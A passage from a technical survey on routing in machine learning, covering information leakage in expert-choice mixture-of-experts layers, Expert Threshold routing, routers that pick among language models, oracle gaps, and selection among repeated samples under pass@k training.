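| | The | bank | raised | its | interest | Last word | Tokens chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending in "rate" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | bank, interest |
| Ending in "income" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | bank, income |

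The first five scores are the same in both sentences because each depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. But the expert processes "interest" only if the next word is "rate".

At "interest", the label is the next word. If both endings are equally likely, the best prediction from the earlier words alone has an expected loss of 1 bit. During training, later layers can infer the ending from whether the expert processed "interest", which reduces the loss to zero. During generation there is no sixth word yet, and the top two of the first five are always "bank" and "interest". The expert would therefore always process "interest", and the model would always predict "rate" with full confidence and be wrong half the time.

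### How much can leak

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a study from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calculated how much information these choices could carry. If each token gets K of N experts on average, each expert picks a fraction R = K/N of the tokens. Counting the possible selections shows that one layer can carry more than

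K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token

With 16 experts and an average of two per token, this is 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits. Nine layers give more than 50 bits, and 15 are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 32,000.

A trained model may use little of this capacity. To look for leakage, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the group from which the experts picked tokens. The training loss was about 10% lower with groups of 512 tokens than with groups of 2,048 or 8,192. When they shuffled tokens across groups before the selection, the drop disappeared. Shuffling leaves the experts and their workload unchanged but separates most tokens from the tokens that follow them, so leakage is the most likely explanation for the drop. The larger groups may still have leaked a little without visibly lowering the loss.

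*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why larger groups leak less. Each expert picks the tokens that score above a cutoff. Given the cutoff, the choice depends only on the token's own score, so information from later tokens can affect it only through the cutoff. Computers store the cutoff with limited precision, often 16 bits. With 16 experts in each of nine layers, the cutoffs can carry at most 2,304 bits for the whole group, which is 4.5 bits per token in a group of 512 tokens but only 0.3 in a group of 8,192. Large leaks per token in long sequences would require cutoffs of unlimited precision.

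### Two separate harms

Leakage makes the training loss look too good, and the model may learn to rely on information it won't have in use. Testing on new text doesn't necessarily expose this, because the later tokens leak again if developers score complete documents with the same top-k rule. A fair test has to use the selector that will run during generation.

The other problem is that the top-k rule can't run during generation, even if no information leaks from later tokens. Shuffling removed the suspicious drop in loss, but each choice still depended on a batch of tokens that doesn't exist when the model writes a reply. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) therefore treats token choice as the safe option for ordinary language models, but notes that it gives every token the same number of experts.

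Neither problem arises in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds. The whole sequence is available in every round, and the masked tokens that serve as labels are not part of the input. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found expert choice consistently preferable for these models.

For models that generate text from left to right, one solution is to rank each token only against earlier ones. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) sets a total number of expert uses for each sequence and divides them among its tokens by score. During generation, an online version stores past scores and compares each new token's scores with them, but it can't revise earlier choices. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) applies the same restriction to a router that chooses which layer to run next. The router makes a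 new choice for each chunk of text, because a single choice based on the first token couldn't adapt to what follows.

### Predicting the top-k choice

Another solution is to keep the top-k rule in training and learn to predict its choices. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) did this for a simpler decision, whether a token goes through a transformer block or skips it. In the best setup, every other block processed only 256 of the 2,048 tokens in a sequence (12.5%). One such model slightly outperformed the best ordinary model trained with the same total computation, and its training steps were more than 60% faster.

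They tested two ways to replace the top-k rule during generation:

- An auxiliary loss trains the router itself to give chosen tokens an output above 0.5 and all others an output below it. A new token goes through the block if its output is above 0.5. The extra loss worsens the main training objective by about 0.2–0.3%.
- A small separate network receives the same input as the router and predicts whether the token will be in the top 256. Its training doesn't affect the rest of the model, so the main objective stays the same.

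Raposo and colleagues report that this prediction quickly reached 99% accuracy, though they give 97% in a caption. Always predicting "skip" would be right 87.5% of the time, so a predictor with 99% accuracy makes 92% fewer errors. If half of those errors are wrong "skip" predictions, the block misses 4% of the tokens it should process. On 256,000 new sequences, switching from the top-k rule to the predictor made little difference to the loss.

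### Why the choice is easy to predict

In winner-takes-all training, the label determines every head's loss and can change which head wins. Later tokens have a more limited effect in top-k routing. They affect the cutoff but not an earlier token's score, so they matter only for tokens that score close to the cutoff.

The cutoff also varies little in long sequences. Suppose the scores are independent and a fixed cutoff lets through 12.5% of tokens in the long run. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the number it lets through will differ from the expected 256 by about 12 on average. The fixed cutoff then disagrees with the top-k rule on about 0.6% of tokens, so 99% accuracy is unsurprising. In the example, where an expert takes two of six tokens, the two rules would disagree on about 15%. Real scores within a text are related, so the cutoff probably varies more than this calculation suggests.

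The auxiliary loss makes the task easier still by pushing scores away from the cutoff. In a later model trained this way, chosen tokens had scores close to 1 and the others close to 0. Given the input, the label then adds very little information about the choice, as with the gradient-based adapter clusters.

### Small errors across many layers

Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found in *MoMa* that even a very accurate predictor may not be good enough. Their model handles both text and images, with separate groups of experts for each. They first trained the model with expert choice, then trained auxiliary routers to predict which tokens the experts would select, using only each token's hidden state. During generation, the auxiliary router decides whether a token goes to an expert, and the original router sets the weight of the expert's output.

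This worked well for the expert layers. The team also built a version that could skip blocks, as in Mixture-of-Depths, and its training loss was slightly lower. But with auxiliary routers in place, it did worse than the version without skipping on every test of new text and images, with a perplexity of 41.4 compared with 39.0 on a collection of web documents.

To find the cause, Lin and colleagues returned to the top-k rule in a smaller model with block skipping, which then outperformed its counterpart without skipping. The advantage disappeared when they replaced more than 0.5% of the model's choices with random ones. They considered an error rate as low as 0.5% impractical for an auxiliary router to achieve.

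Errors accumulate because the routers make many choices for each token. The smaller model had 40 layers, and tokens could skip every other one, so each token was subject to 20 choices. If errors were independent and 0.5% of choices were wrong, nearly 10% of tokens would be misrouted at least once. At 1%, it would be 18%. Wrongly skipping a token also affects later tokens, which can't use it in that block. The altered hidden states then reach the next router and can cause further errors there. Errors matter less in expert layers, probably because another expert can still process a token that one expert misses.

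Raposo and colleagues, by contrast, saw little harm from errors of about 1%. The results may differ partly because Raposo and colleagues compared a model with itself under two selectors, while Lin and colleagues tested whether a model could keep a small lead over another. Random errors may also do more damage than a trained predictor's errors, which probably fall mostly on tokens near the cutoff. But randomness can't be the full explanation, because the larger MoMa model lost its lead with trained auxiliary routers.

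### Using the same cutoff in training and generation

Expert Threshold routing, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced in March 2026, removes the need to predict top-k choices by no longer making them, except at the start of training. Each expert has a running cutoff:

1. The expert processes every token that scores above its current cutoff.
2. After each training batch, the system finds the score that would have let through exactly the intended share of tokens, such as one in 16.
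3. It moves the cutoff slightly toward that score, keeping 99.9% of the old value and adding 0.1% of the new one.
4. After training, the cutoff stays fixed and the expert applies the same test to each new token.

The cutoff depends only on earlier batches, so later tokens can't influence a choice. With a cutoff of 0.55, the expert in the six-word example would process "bank" and "interest" whichever word followed. If that word were "income", the expert would process it too, so its workload would vary between two and three tokens. Because the cutoff takes time to settle, training used ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps.

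The comparison used models with 575 million and 2.4 billion parameters. In the table, CORE is a set of language tasks on which random guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 100. All the expert-choice models used running cutoffs during testing, so their scores are achievable in deployment.

| Routing | Smaller model: loss | Smaller model: CORE | Larger model: loss | Larger model: CORE |
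|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice with a balancing penalty | 2.892 | 15.9 | 2.687 | 22.3 |
| Expert choice, groups of about 2,000 tokens | 2.910 | 17.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Expert choice, groups of at least 256,000 tokens | 2.843 | 19.9 | 2.621 | 25.0 |
| Expert Threshold | 2.844 | 19.9 | 2.620 | 25.1 |

Expert Threshold routing clearly had a lower loss than token choice. With it, the larger model reached token choice's final loss using 1.6 times fewer training tokens. The CORE results are less reliable, because removing the initial period of expert choice left the smaller model's loss unchanged at 2.844 but lowered its CORE score to 16.9.

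The new method did not outperform expert choice with very large groups, as expected, because the cutoff of a very large group barely changes from batch to batch. With groups of about 2,000 tokens, the loss rose from 2.874 in training to 2.910 in testing, while with groups of about 512,000 it rose only from 2.840 to 2.843. Training loss was also higher with the small groups than with the large ones, so there was no sign of the suspicious drop that Wang and colleagues saw with 512 tokens. The mismatch with the small groups seems to come mainly from unstable cutoffs.

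Expert Threshold routing gives up perfectly equal workloads in return for consistent choices. During training, the researchers kept each expert's load between half and one and a half times its target, but rarely had to intervene. Generation has no such limit, so a long run of code or mathematics requests could overload the experts that specialize in them.

### Predictable choices and good choices

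A selector can match the training rule perfectly and still perform badly if the rule is poor. In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models that can send a token through the same layers up to three times. Every token gets the first pass, two-thirds also get the second, and one-third get all three. The table compares several ways of choosing which tokens get the extra passes, in a model based on a 360-million-parameter design.

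| Selection method | Agreement with top-k | Positions that never got a third pass | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not applicable | 0% | 39.1% |
| Separate predictor | 89.2% | 0% | 39.4% |
| Auxiliary loss, a poor setting | 100.0% | 65.9% | 35.5% |
| Auxiliary loss, the chosen setting | 99.2% | 0.1% | 40.1% |

The selector that agreed perfectly with the top-k rule did worse than random selection. Its router gave the third pass to nearly the same one-third of positions in every text, whatever the words there, so its choices were easy to predict but useless for deciding which tokens needed more computation. A selector can therefore agree with a top-k rule without agreeing with oracle selection.

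In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the gap between the deployed selector and oracle selection. They studied token-choice models, which have no leakage problem. For each token in correct solutions to hard math problems, they compared the router's chosen set of experts in the final expert layer with 32 randomly varied sets of the same size. The best set was the one that assigned the highest probability to the actual next token, so finding it required the label. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens grouped by the average probability the alternative sets assigned to the correct token.

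| Average probability from alternative sets | Share of tokens | Probability with the router's set | Probability with the best set | Router's set was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

The gap averages about 3 points over all tokens but reaches 20 points on the hardest ones. The router's set was the best of the 33 for 0.8% of these tokens, less than the 3% expected from a random pick. That figure understates the router's performance, since its set ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% by chance. The best set also benefits from luck, because it is chosen from 33 candidates after the fact, using the label.

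Yoon and colleagues attribute the gap to how sparse models learn. Unlike multiple choice learning, which runs every head on each example, a sparse layer runs only the chosen experts, so training never shows whether a different set would have done better on the same token. The researchers compared different sets and trained only the final layer's router on which had done better, leaving the experts unchanged. This changed less than 0.001% of the model's weights but shifted its results on competition math problems, which suggests that a better router could close part of the gap.

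## Choosing one language model for each query

Routers inside a transformer pick experts for every token. An online service can also use a router to send each query to one of several complete language models. The models differ in price and in which queries they answer correctly, and the router has to choose one before any of them has answered.

### Learning from past answers

To train such a router, developers send a large set of queries with known answers to every model in the pool and mark each reply as correct or incorrect. Lu and colleagues collected about 2.8 million marked replies from nine models and 57 datasets. The router learns to estimate each model's probability of answering correctly from the text of a query. It then picks the model with the highest estimate or, if cost matters, the highest estimate after subtracting a penalty for the model's price.

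Nearest-neighbor routing is one of the simplest methods. An encoder, usually a small language model, turns every query into a list of numbers so that similar queries get similar lists. For a new query, the router finds the most similar training queries, perhaps 100, and counts how many each model answered correctly. If model A got 62 right and model B got 70, the router sends the new query to B. Other routers use a neural network trained on the same records or learn from comparisons between pairs of models.

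### The routing plateau

Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers on five benchmarks, using six encoders. The table gives average accuracy over the encoders.

| Benchmark | Models in the pool | Best router | Nearest neighbors | Range of the top five routers | Oracle's lead over the best router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 points | about 11 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38% | 68.36% | 0.07 points | about 14 points |
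| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12% | 82.08% | 0.23 points | about 13 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.85% | 86.78% | 0.21 points | about 11 points |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51% | 67.16% | 0.52 points | about 30 points |

The best single combinations of router and encoder came slightly closer to the oracle but still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below it. Nearest-neighbor routing ranked first, second or third on every benchmark. The researchers found no statistically significant differences among the top five routers, a pattern they call the routing plateau.

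The routers also gained little over using one model for every query, although the oracle beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points. On RouterBench, two routers scored exactly 80.27% with several different encoders, probably because they sent every query to the same model. The best router scored only 0.12 points more.

### Overall strength and individual queries

Lu and colleagues think that the routers learn which models are strong overall but not which will succeed on a particular query. To test this, they looked at hard queries, which only a few models answered correctly (one to three in a pool of nine). On Nine-by-30k, 14% of queries were hard. The routers picked a wrong model for 66% of these, compared with 7% of the easier queries. Across the five benchmarks, hard queries accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the oracle and the routers.

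The routers chose almost the same models for hard queries as for all queries, mostly the strongest ones, although the correct answers to hard queries came more evenly from the whole pool.

This fits the explanation, but it follows partly from how hard queries are defined. Most models fail on these queries, so a random pick from nine models would be right at most a third of the time. Even the best label-free rule could score poorly on them. Suppose the strongest model has a 60% chance of success on every query of some kind and the others have 50%. The best rule always picks the strongest model, so it fails on every query that only weaker models happen to get right.

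Some pairs of routers disagreed on as many as 70% of queries, but the typical difference in accuracy between two routers was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. When two routers picked different models, the models were usually both right or both wrong. In the remaining cases, each router picked the right model about half the time.

Results from LLMRouterBench, a benchmark with 33 models and 21 datasets, also suggest that routers learn mainly broad patterns. Shihab and colleagues list average scores of 68.01% for the best fixed choice, 71.94% for the best router and 91.64% for the oracle. Sending each query to the model that did best on its dataset in hindsight scores 73.10%, which is higher than the best router. Recognizing the type of task still isn't enough to match the oracle, since the best router was 15.6 points below the oracle within the reading and question-answering tasks of Nine-by-30k.

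Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 queries, used a larger encoder and fine-tuned it for routing, but the average accuracy of eight routers rose only 1.24 points, from 68.14% to 69.38%. The larger encoder alone added 0.13 points, while more data and fine-tuning together added 1.19. Nearest-neighbor routing with the same data and larger encoder, but no fine-tuning, also reached 69.38%. The routers were still about 13 points below the oracle.

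Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers more information than the query, such as the beginning of each model's answer. This could show where a model has difficulty, but the service would have to pay for several partial answers.

### How certain the gap is

Shihab and colleagues measured the gap with eight small models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. They wanted a confidence interval that stayed valid even though they used the same questions to find the best model and to measure the oracle's lead over it. An ordinary interval treats the best model as known in advance, but with only a few hundred questions, the highest-scoring model may not be the best.

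The method puts a confidence interval around the accuracy of the oracle and of each model. For an overall error rate of 5%, it allows 2.5% for the oracle and divides the other 2.5% among the eight models. The lower limit for the gap is the oracle's lower limit minus the highest upper limit among the models. The upper limit for the gap is the oracle's upper limit minus the highest lower limit among the models.

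On MMLU, for example, the oracle's interval is about 87% to 95% and the best model's is about 52% to 69%, so the gap could be anywhere from 18 to 43 points.

| Benchmark | Best fixed choice | Oracle | Oracle's lead | 95% interval for the lead | Best router's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 points | 1.6–18.1 | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 points | 16.2–39.3 | 2.6 points |
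| GSM8K (school math) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 points | 4.1–35.6 | 1.5 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 points | 18.1–42.6 | 2.3 points |

Shihab and colleagues call the gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points certified, but these figures are estimates. The intervals guarantee only that the gap is above 1.6 points on ARC-Challenge and above 18.1 points on MMLU.

The best router recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of the estimated gaps. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, its gains were three to eight extra correct answers. The researchers also calculated an interval for the best of eleven policies (three routers, including this one, and the eight fixed choices). The lower limit was zero on every benchmark, so the data do not establish that routing helped. The upper limits were between 12 and 21 points, so the data also do not rule out much larger gains than those observed.

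### What a failed router shows

A router can fail even if the query contains all the information it needs. Suppose model A is right whenever the number in the query is even, and model B is right whenever it is odd. A nearest-neighbor router that compares queries by topic would do no better than chance.

In Shihab and colleagues' audit, the full text of a question determines, in principle, which models answer it correctly. The researchers ran the models without random sampling, so each model always gives the same answer to a given question, and each question has only one correct answer. The best possible label-free selection based on the full question therefore equals the oracle.

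To reach that level, a router would have to solve the question itself or predict each model's mistakes in detail. The routers in the audit had only a few hundred questions per benchmark to learn from, so their failure shows that this is hard to learn but doesn't show that the information is missing.

Shihab and colleagues tested selectors that run all eight models before choosing, but seeing the answers did not solve the problem either. The best selector checked the answers and scored 89.3% on ARC-Challenge, slightly above the best router's 88.7%. It did not help on the other benchmarks.

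### Correct answers by chance

When models sample their answers, part of the oracle's lead over a router comes from chance, which the router can't exploit because it chooses a model before the answers are sampled. If two models each have a 50% chance of answering any query correctly, independently of each other, the oracle scores 75% and every router scores 50%, so better routing can't close any of the 25-point gap.

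Chen gives a general formula. If model m answers a particular query correctly with probability pₘ, and the models' answers are independent, the part of the oracle's score that no choice made in advance can reach is

1 − ∏ₘ(1 − pₘ) − maxₘ pₘ

The product is the probability that every model fails, so the first two terms give the probability of at least one correct answer. The last term is the best model's probability of success on that query. For the two models above, the result is 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25.

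Independence is a reasonable assumption if each model samples its answer separately. Without it, the success probabilities do not determine the oracle's score. Two models that each succeed 50% of the time give an oracle score of 50% if they always succeed together and 100% if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

Chen applied the formula to 30 recorded answers from each of 11 open models.

| Benchmark | Best model for each question | Any correct answer | Difference | Questions with a difference |
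|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.980% | 99.351% | 0.371 points | 13 of 500 |
| MATH-500 | 87.713% | 91.255% | 3.542 points | 113 of 500 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.694% | 87.794% | 5.100 points | 73 of 198 |

The differences are small on average because most questions show no difference. For example, if one model always answers a question correctly, the others cannot improve on it. Among questions that did show a difference, it averaged 14 to 16 points on all three benchmarks.

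These figures do not measure the oracle's lead over a router or over the best fixed choice. On GSM8K, the best fixed choice scored 96.320%, about 3 points below the oracle, so this kind of chance accounted for roughly an eighth of that lead. If a benchmark records only one answer per model, its data can't be used to estimate this share, because every estimated probability is 0 or 1 and the formula always gives zero.

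Luck can also affect the first column of the table. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may pick the same option almost every time, especially at the low level of randomness Chen used. If that option happens to be correct, the model appears to know the answer.

Such guesses can produce a very high oracle score. If eight models each guess independently among four options, each will be right 25% of the time, but at least one will be right on 90% of questions. Three of the four benchmarks in Shihab and colleagues' audit have four options per question, so lucky guesses probably account for part of the gap there. They are less likely to explain the 20-point gap on GSM8K, where models have to produce a number.

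*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar comparison for routing within one model. An oracle that chose between the normal way of running the model and ten alternatives scored 23 to 43 points higher than the normal way. An oracle choosing among independent attempts with the same accuracies would have scored even higher. As a stricter test, the paper counts an alternative as successful on a query only if it is right in two separate attempts. This removes many lucky successes, but it also penalizes good, inconsistent alternatives.

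### Five training seeds and nine different models

When evaluators estimate each model's success rate from a few answers, the highest estimate is often too high by chance. *The Capability Frontier* shows that this makes oracle scores too high on average, and that the error shrinks as evaluators collect more answers per query.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, 2026) measured the effect with models that should differ very little. They trained one vision-language model five times on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 new problems. A version counted as solving a problem if its estimated success rate was at least 10%, which meant at least two correct answers out of 16. Choosing the best version for each problem scored 11.3 points higher than using the best single version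 for all of them.

To see how large a lead chance alone would produce, the researchers pooled the 80 results for each problem, shuffled them and assigned 16 to each version. This preserved each problem's difficulty but removed any real difference between versions. The oracle still led by 9.6 points on average.

Another check used eight of each version's answers to make the choices and the other eight to score those choices, and the lead fell to 2.0 points. With 64 new answers per version instead of 16, the lead was 5.8 points in the real data and 4.7 in the shuffled data. None of the routers tested produced a detectable gain.

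The versions may still differ slightly. In simulations where one version truly led by about 5 points, the shuffling test detected the lead only half the time with 16 answers per version, and 90% of the time with 64.

Lu and colleagues found that sampling had much less effect. They had each of their nine models answer the 5,000 test queries of Nine-by-30k ten more times, and counted a model as right on a query if most of its new answers were right. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Its lead over the best router fell from 14.3 to 13.3 points, so 93% of the gap remained.

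Differences between the model pools probably explain most of the contrast. Cakiroglu and colleagues' five versions shared a starting model and training problems, and their average success rates were all between 35.5% and 37.6%. Lu and colleagues' models came from several developers, ranged from about 4 billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, and included one specialized in code. Such models have learned different things, and a model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it when asked again.

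The two checks also measure different things. Lu and colleagues kept the router's score at 68.4%, which came from the original single answers, and did not rescore it using the majority results. A majority vote can also create a gap itself. Suppose two models each have a 60% chance of answering any query correctly, and every answer is independent. Each model has a 63% chance of getting at least six of its ten answers right. The oracle needs only one of them to do so, so it scores about 87%, although any single answer has only a 60% chance of being right. The 93% is good evidence that the gap isn't mainly due to chance in single samples, but it does not measure how much a router could recover.

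Real differences between models are useful only if a router can predict them. When Cakiroglu and colleagues combined their five versions with five trained from a smaller model, one of their tests detected differences that chance and overall strength did not explain, but the routers still gained nothing. In another test, they altered the results so that a feature of each problem determined which version had an advantage. A nearest-neighbor router then recovered 7.9 points of the oracle's 14.6-point lead.

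They also trained versions more heavily on two different datasets, which created real specialists. The routers still gained nothing when a problem counted as solved at a 10% success rate, because the stronger version usually met this low threshold on both datasets. At a 70% threshold, one router gained 3.8 points over the best fixed choice. This was the only clearly positive result in 36 comparisons, so it may be luck.

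### Errors in the marks

The marks have so far been assumed to be correct. But many queries have no answer key, so developers often use another language model as a judge to mark the answers. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) compared a judge's marks with the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests. The pool had four of Google's Gemma 4 models, from 2 to 31 billion parameters.

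| Test | Marked by | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU | Answer key | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Answer key | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

The judge underestimated the larger model's usefulness on MMLU and overestimated it on MedQA. Garg and Sagtani suggest that it marked down correct but brief or unfinished answers on MMLU, and that confident medical prose skewed its scores on MedQA. A router trained on these scores would use the larger model too rarely for questions like those in MMLU and too often for questions like those in MedQA. The judge was also one of the four models tested, which may have affected its scores.

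Using the answer key did not remove every error. Length limits cut off 65% of the replies on MMLU and 57% on MedQA. The comparison with the key left out replies in which the researchers' program could not find a chosen option. On MMLU, these were 12.4% of the smallest model's replies and 5.4% of the largest model's.

Garg and Sagtani also trained three routers on general instructions, using the smallest model that earned full marks as the target. The 2-billion-parameter model was the target in 79.3% of cases, and the routers learned to pick it almost every time. A router that received random numbers instead of information about the query did equally well. When the researchers gave the rarer targets more weight, the router began to use all four models, but it matched the target only 41.6% of the time. These instructions have no answer key, so the experiment can't show how much of the imbalance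 came from the judge.

Judge errors probably matter less in Lu and colleagues' results on Nine-by-30k, because they marked most replies with fixed rules and used a language model only for a few open-ended tasks when the rules failed.

### When choosing a model means predicting the answer

The student dropout study by Crosse and colleagues used ordinary statistical models instead of language models. In its main setting, the oracle beat the best fixed choice by 6.3 points, and no selector recovered any of that gain. Across 16 settings with different observation periods and prediction horizons, the oracle's lead averaged 9.7 points, but a selector trained to imitate the oracle did worse than the best fixed choice in every one.

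This gap comes from the binary outcome rather than from sampling noise, since the trained models always give the same prediction for the same student. A student either drops out or stays, so whenever the five models disagree, at least one is right. Choosing a correct model then amounts to predicting whether the student will drop out, just as choosing between experts A and B meant predicting the label. To beat the best model, the selector has to make this prediction more accurately than that model does, using mostly the same information.

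Crosse and colleagues tested whether a better description of each student would help. They found each student's ten most similar students in the training data and compared which model had done best for them. On average, only 39% had the same best model, partly because several models were often nearly tied. Removing the 28 measures of student behavior and leaving only the models' predictions lowered the selector's accuracy from 75.2% to 74.8%. Adding 13 measures of how much the models disagreed left it at 74.7%.

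Ten times as much training data raised the selector's accuracy by 1.3 points, but the best fixed choice improved just as much.

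## Repeated sampling: rewarding the best attempt, submitting one

A router chooses a model before any answer exists. A system can also sample several answers from one model, read them all and submit one.

Researchers call the oracle's score pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

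With p = 30% and k = 8, all eight attempts fail about 6% of the time, so pass@8 is about 94%. Submitting one of the eight at random still succeeds only 30% of the time.

The formula applies to one question at a time. A model that always solves 30% of questions and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 30%, but its pass@8 is 30% too. A selector cannot raise its score, because the attempts at any given question are either all correct or all wrong.

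### Training for the best of k attempts

Reinforcement learning usually rewards each attempt separately, which raises pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, reward the group of attempts instead. If p(x) is the model's chance of solving question x, their objective is

Jₖ = E[1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ]

Like the minimum loss in multiple choice learning, pass@k counts only the best attempt. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 8, the slope is 5.6 for a question the model solves 5% of the time, 0.66 at 30%, and less than a millionth at 90%.

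In practice, the method samples n attempts at each question and checks them against the label. A correct attempt receives a reward of k/n. A wrong attempt receives k/n times the chance that a random draw of k − 1 other attempts includes a correct one. With 16 attempts and k = 8, a wrong attempt receives 47% as much reward as a correct one if only one attempt is correct, and 95% as much if four are. Training therefore only weakly discourages wrong answers to questions that the model already sometimes solves.

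Rewarding the best attempt can favor variety that a weak selector cannot use. Suppose one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves every question 30% of the time. Their pass@8 scores are 50% and 94%, so the second model ranks higher on the training objective. If the system submits a random attempt, the first model does better, answering 50% of questions correctly on average against 30% for the second.

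Walder and Karkhanis measured a milder version of this trade-off. On held-out competition math problems, training the model Gemma 2 9B for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@8 from 37.1% to 42.6% and lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems, pass@8 rose from 71.1% to 76.8% and pass@1 fell from 67.4% to 63.6%.

The fall in pass@1 is a little puzzling, because on any single question a higher p improves both measures. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall to the weights that all questions share, since an update that helps with a hard question can hurt performance on others. The pass@k objective gives hard questions far more influence. In five training runs of a small math model with k = 8, pass@8 rose by an average of 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by an average of 2.40.

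The loss is sometimes avoidable. When Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1, pass@k improved and pass@1 was no worse. On a set of grid puzzles where ordinary training stalled, training with k = 8 raised Gemma's pass@1 from 2.0% to 26.7%, probably because varied attempts found solutions the model could then learn from.

Later work has refined the training signal. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose rewards average zero after a baseline is subtracted, which is meant to make training more stable. Mahajan and colleagues, who give each attempt its own adapter, first considered crediting an attempt only if it was the sole success. Two successes would then provide no training signal, so they instead reward one correct attempt, chosen at random. On Sudoku, a single adapter with five times the rank did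 no better than one of ordinary rank, so extra parameters don't explain the gain from using five adapters. These methods improve the set of attempts but don't choose which one to submit.

### Voting and confidence

A system's selector determines how much of pass@k it keeps. The table shows results for eight independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success. Ties are broken at random, and the system with a verifier submits the first attempt that the verifier accepts.

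| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 30% |
| Majority vote, if all wrong attempts give the same answer | 13% |
| Majority vote, if no two wrong attempts agree | 77% |
| Verifier that accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones | 86% |
| Exact checker | 94% |

Majority vote submits the most common answer, even if it has less than half of the votes. It works when wrong answers are scattered and fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results for 32 attempts per question, excluding questions on which the attempts were all correct or all wrong. On school math problems, voting picked a correct attempt 99.7% of the time when most attempts were correct, but 19.3% of the time when correct attempts were the minority, slightly less often than a random pick would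 (21.7%).

When a question has several valid answers, voting can fail even if most attempts are correct. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four valid answers each appear 15% of the time and one invalid answer appears 40% of the time. A random attempt is valid 60% of the time, but the invalid answer wins the vote, and more attempts make this more certain. With eight attempts, a perfect checker would find a valid answer 99.9% of the time.

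They tested this on questions about cause and effect, such as which variables to adjust for when estimating a treatment's effect. Several sets of variables can be valid, and a program can check each one against a diagram of the causes. In 39% of the cases where at least one of the eight attempts was valid, a single invalid answer had the most votes. Their checker selected a correct answer 42.1% of the time. On the same attempts, majority vote, the model's confidence, a learned reward model and a language model acting as judge were each right about 30% of the time.

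Confidence usually means the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Selecting by confidence has much the same weakness as voting, because the model also assigns high probability to mistakes it makes often.

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the oracle's score and the selected score side by side. The models tested plan disaster responses by connecting software tools, such as one that maps floods and another that assesses damage. A plan counts as correct only if it matches an expert's. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with 32 attempts at each of 183 tasks.

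| How the system generated plans | Tasks with a correct plan | Correct plan selected by vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, basic prompt | 139 | 121 |
| Tree search | 153 | 131 |
| Independent attempts, tree search's prompt | 154 | 129 |

Tree search found more correct plans than the basic method, but independent attempts with the same prompt found just as many, so the tree structure added no measurable benefit. Selection also lost most of the benefit of further attempts. After eight attempts, tree search had found correct plans for 143 tasks, and the vote selected a correct plan for 131 of them. Another 24 attempts raised the number of tasks with a correct plan to 153, but the vote still selected correctly for only 131.

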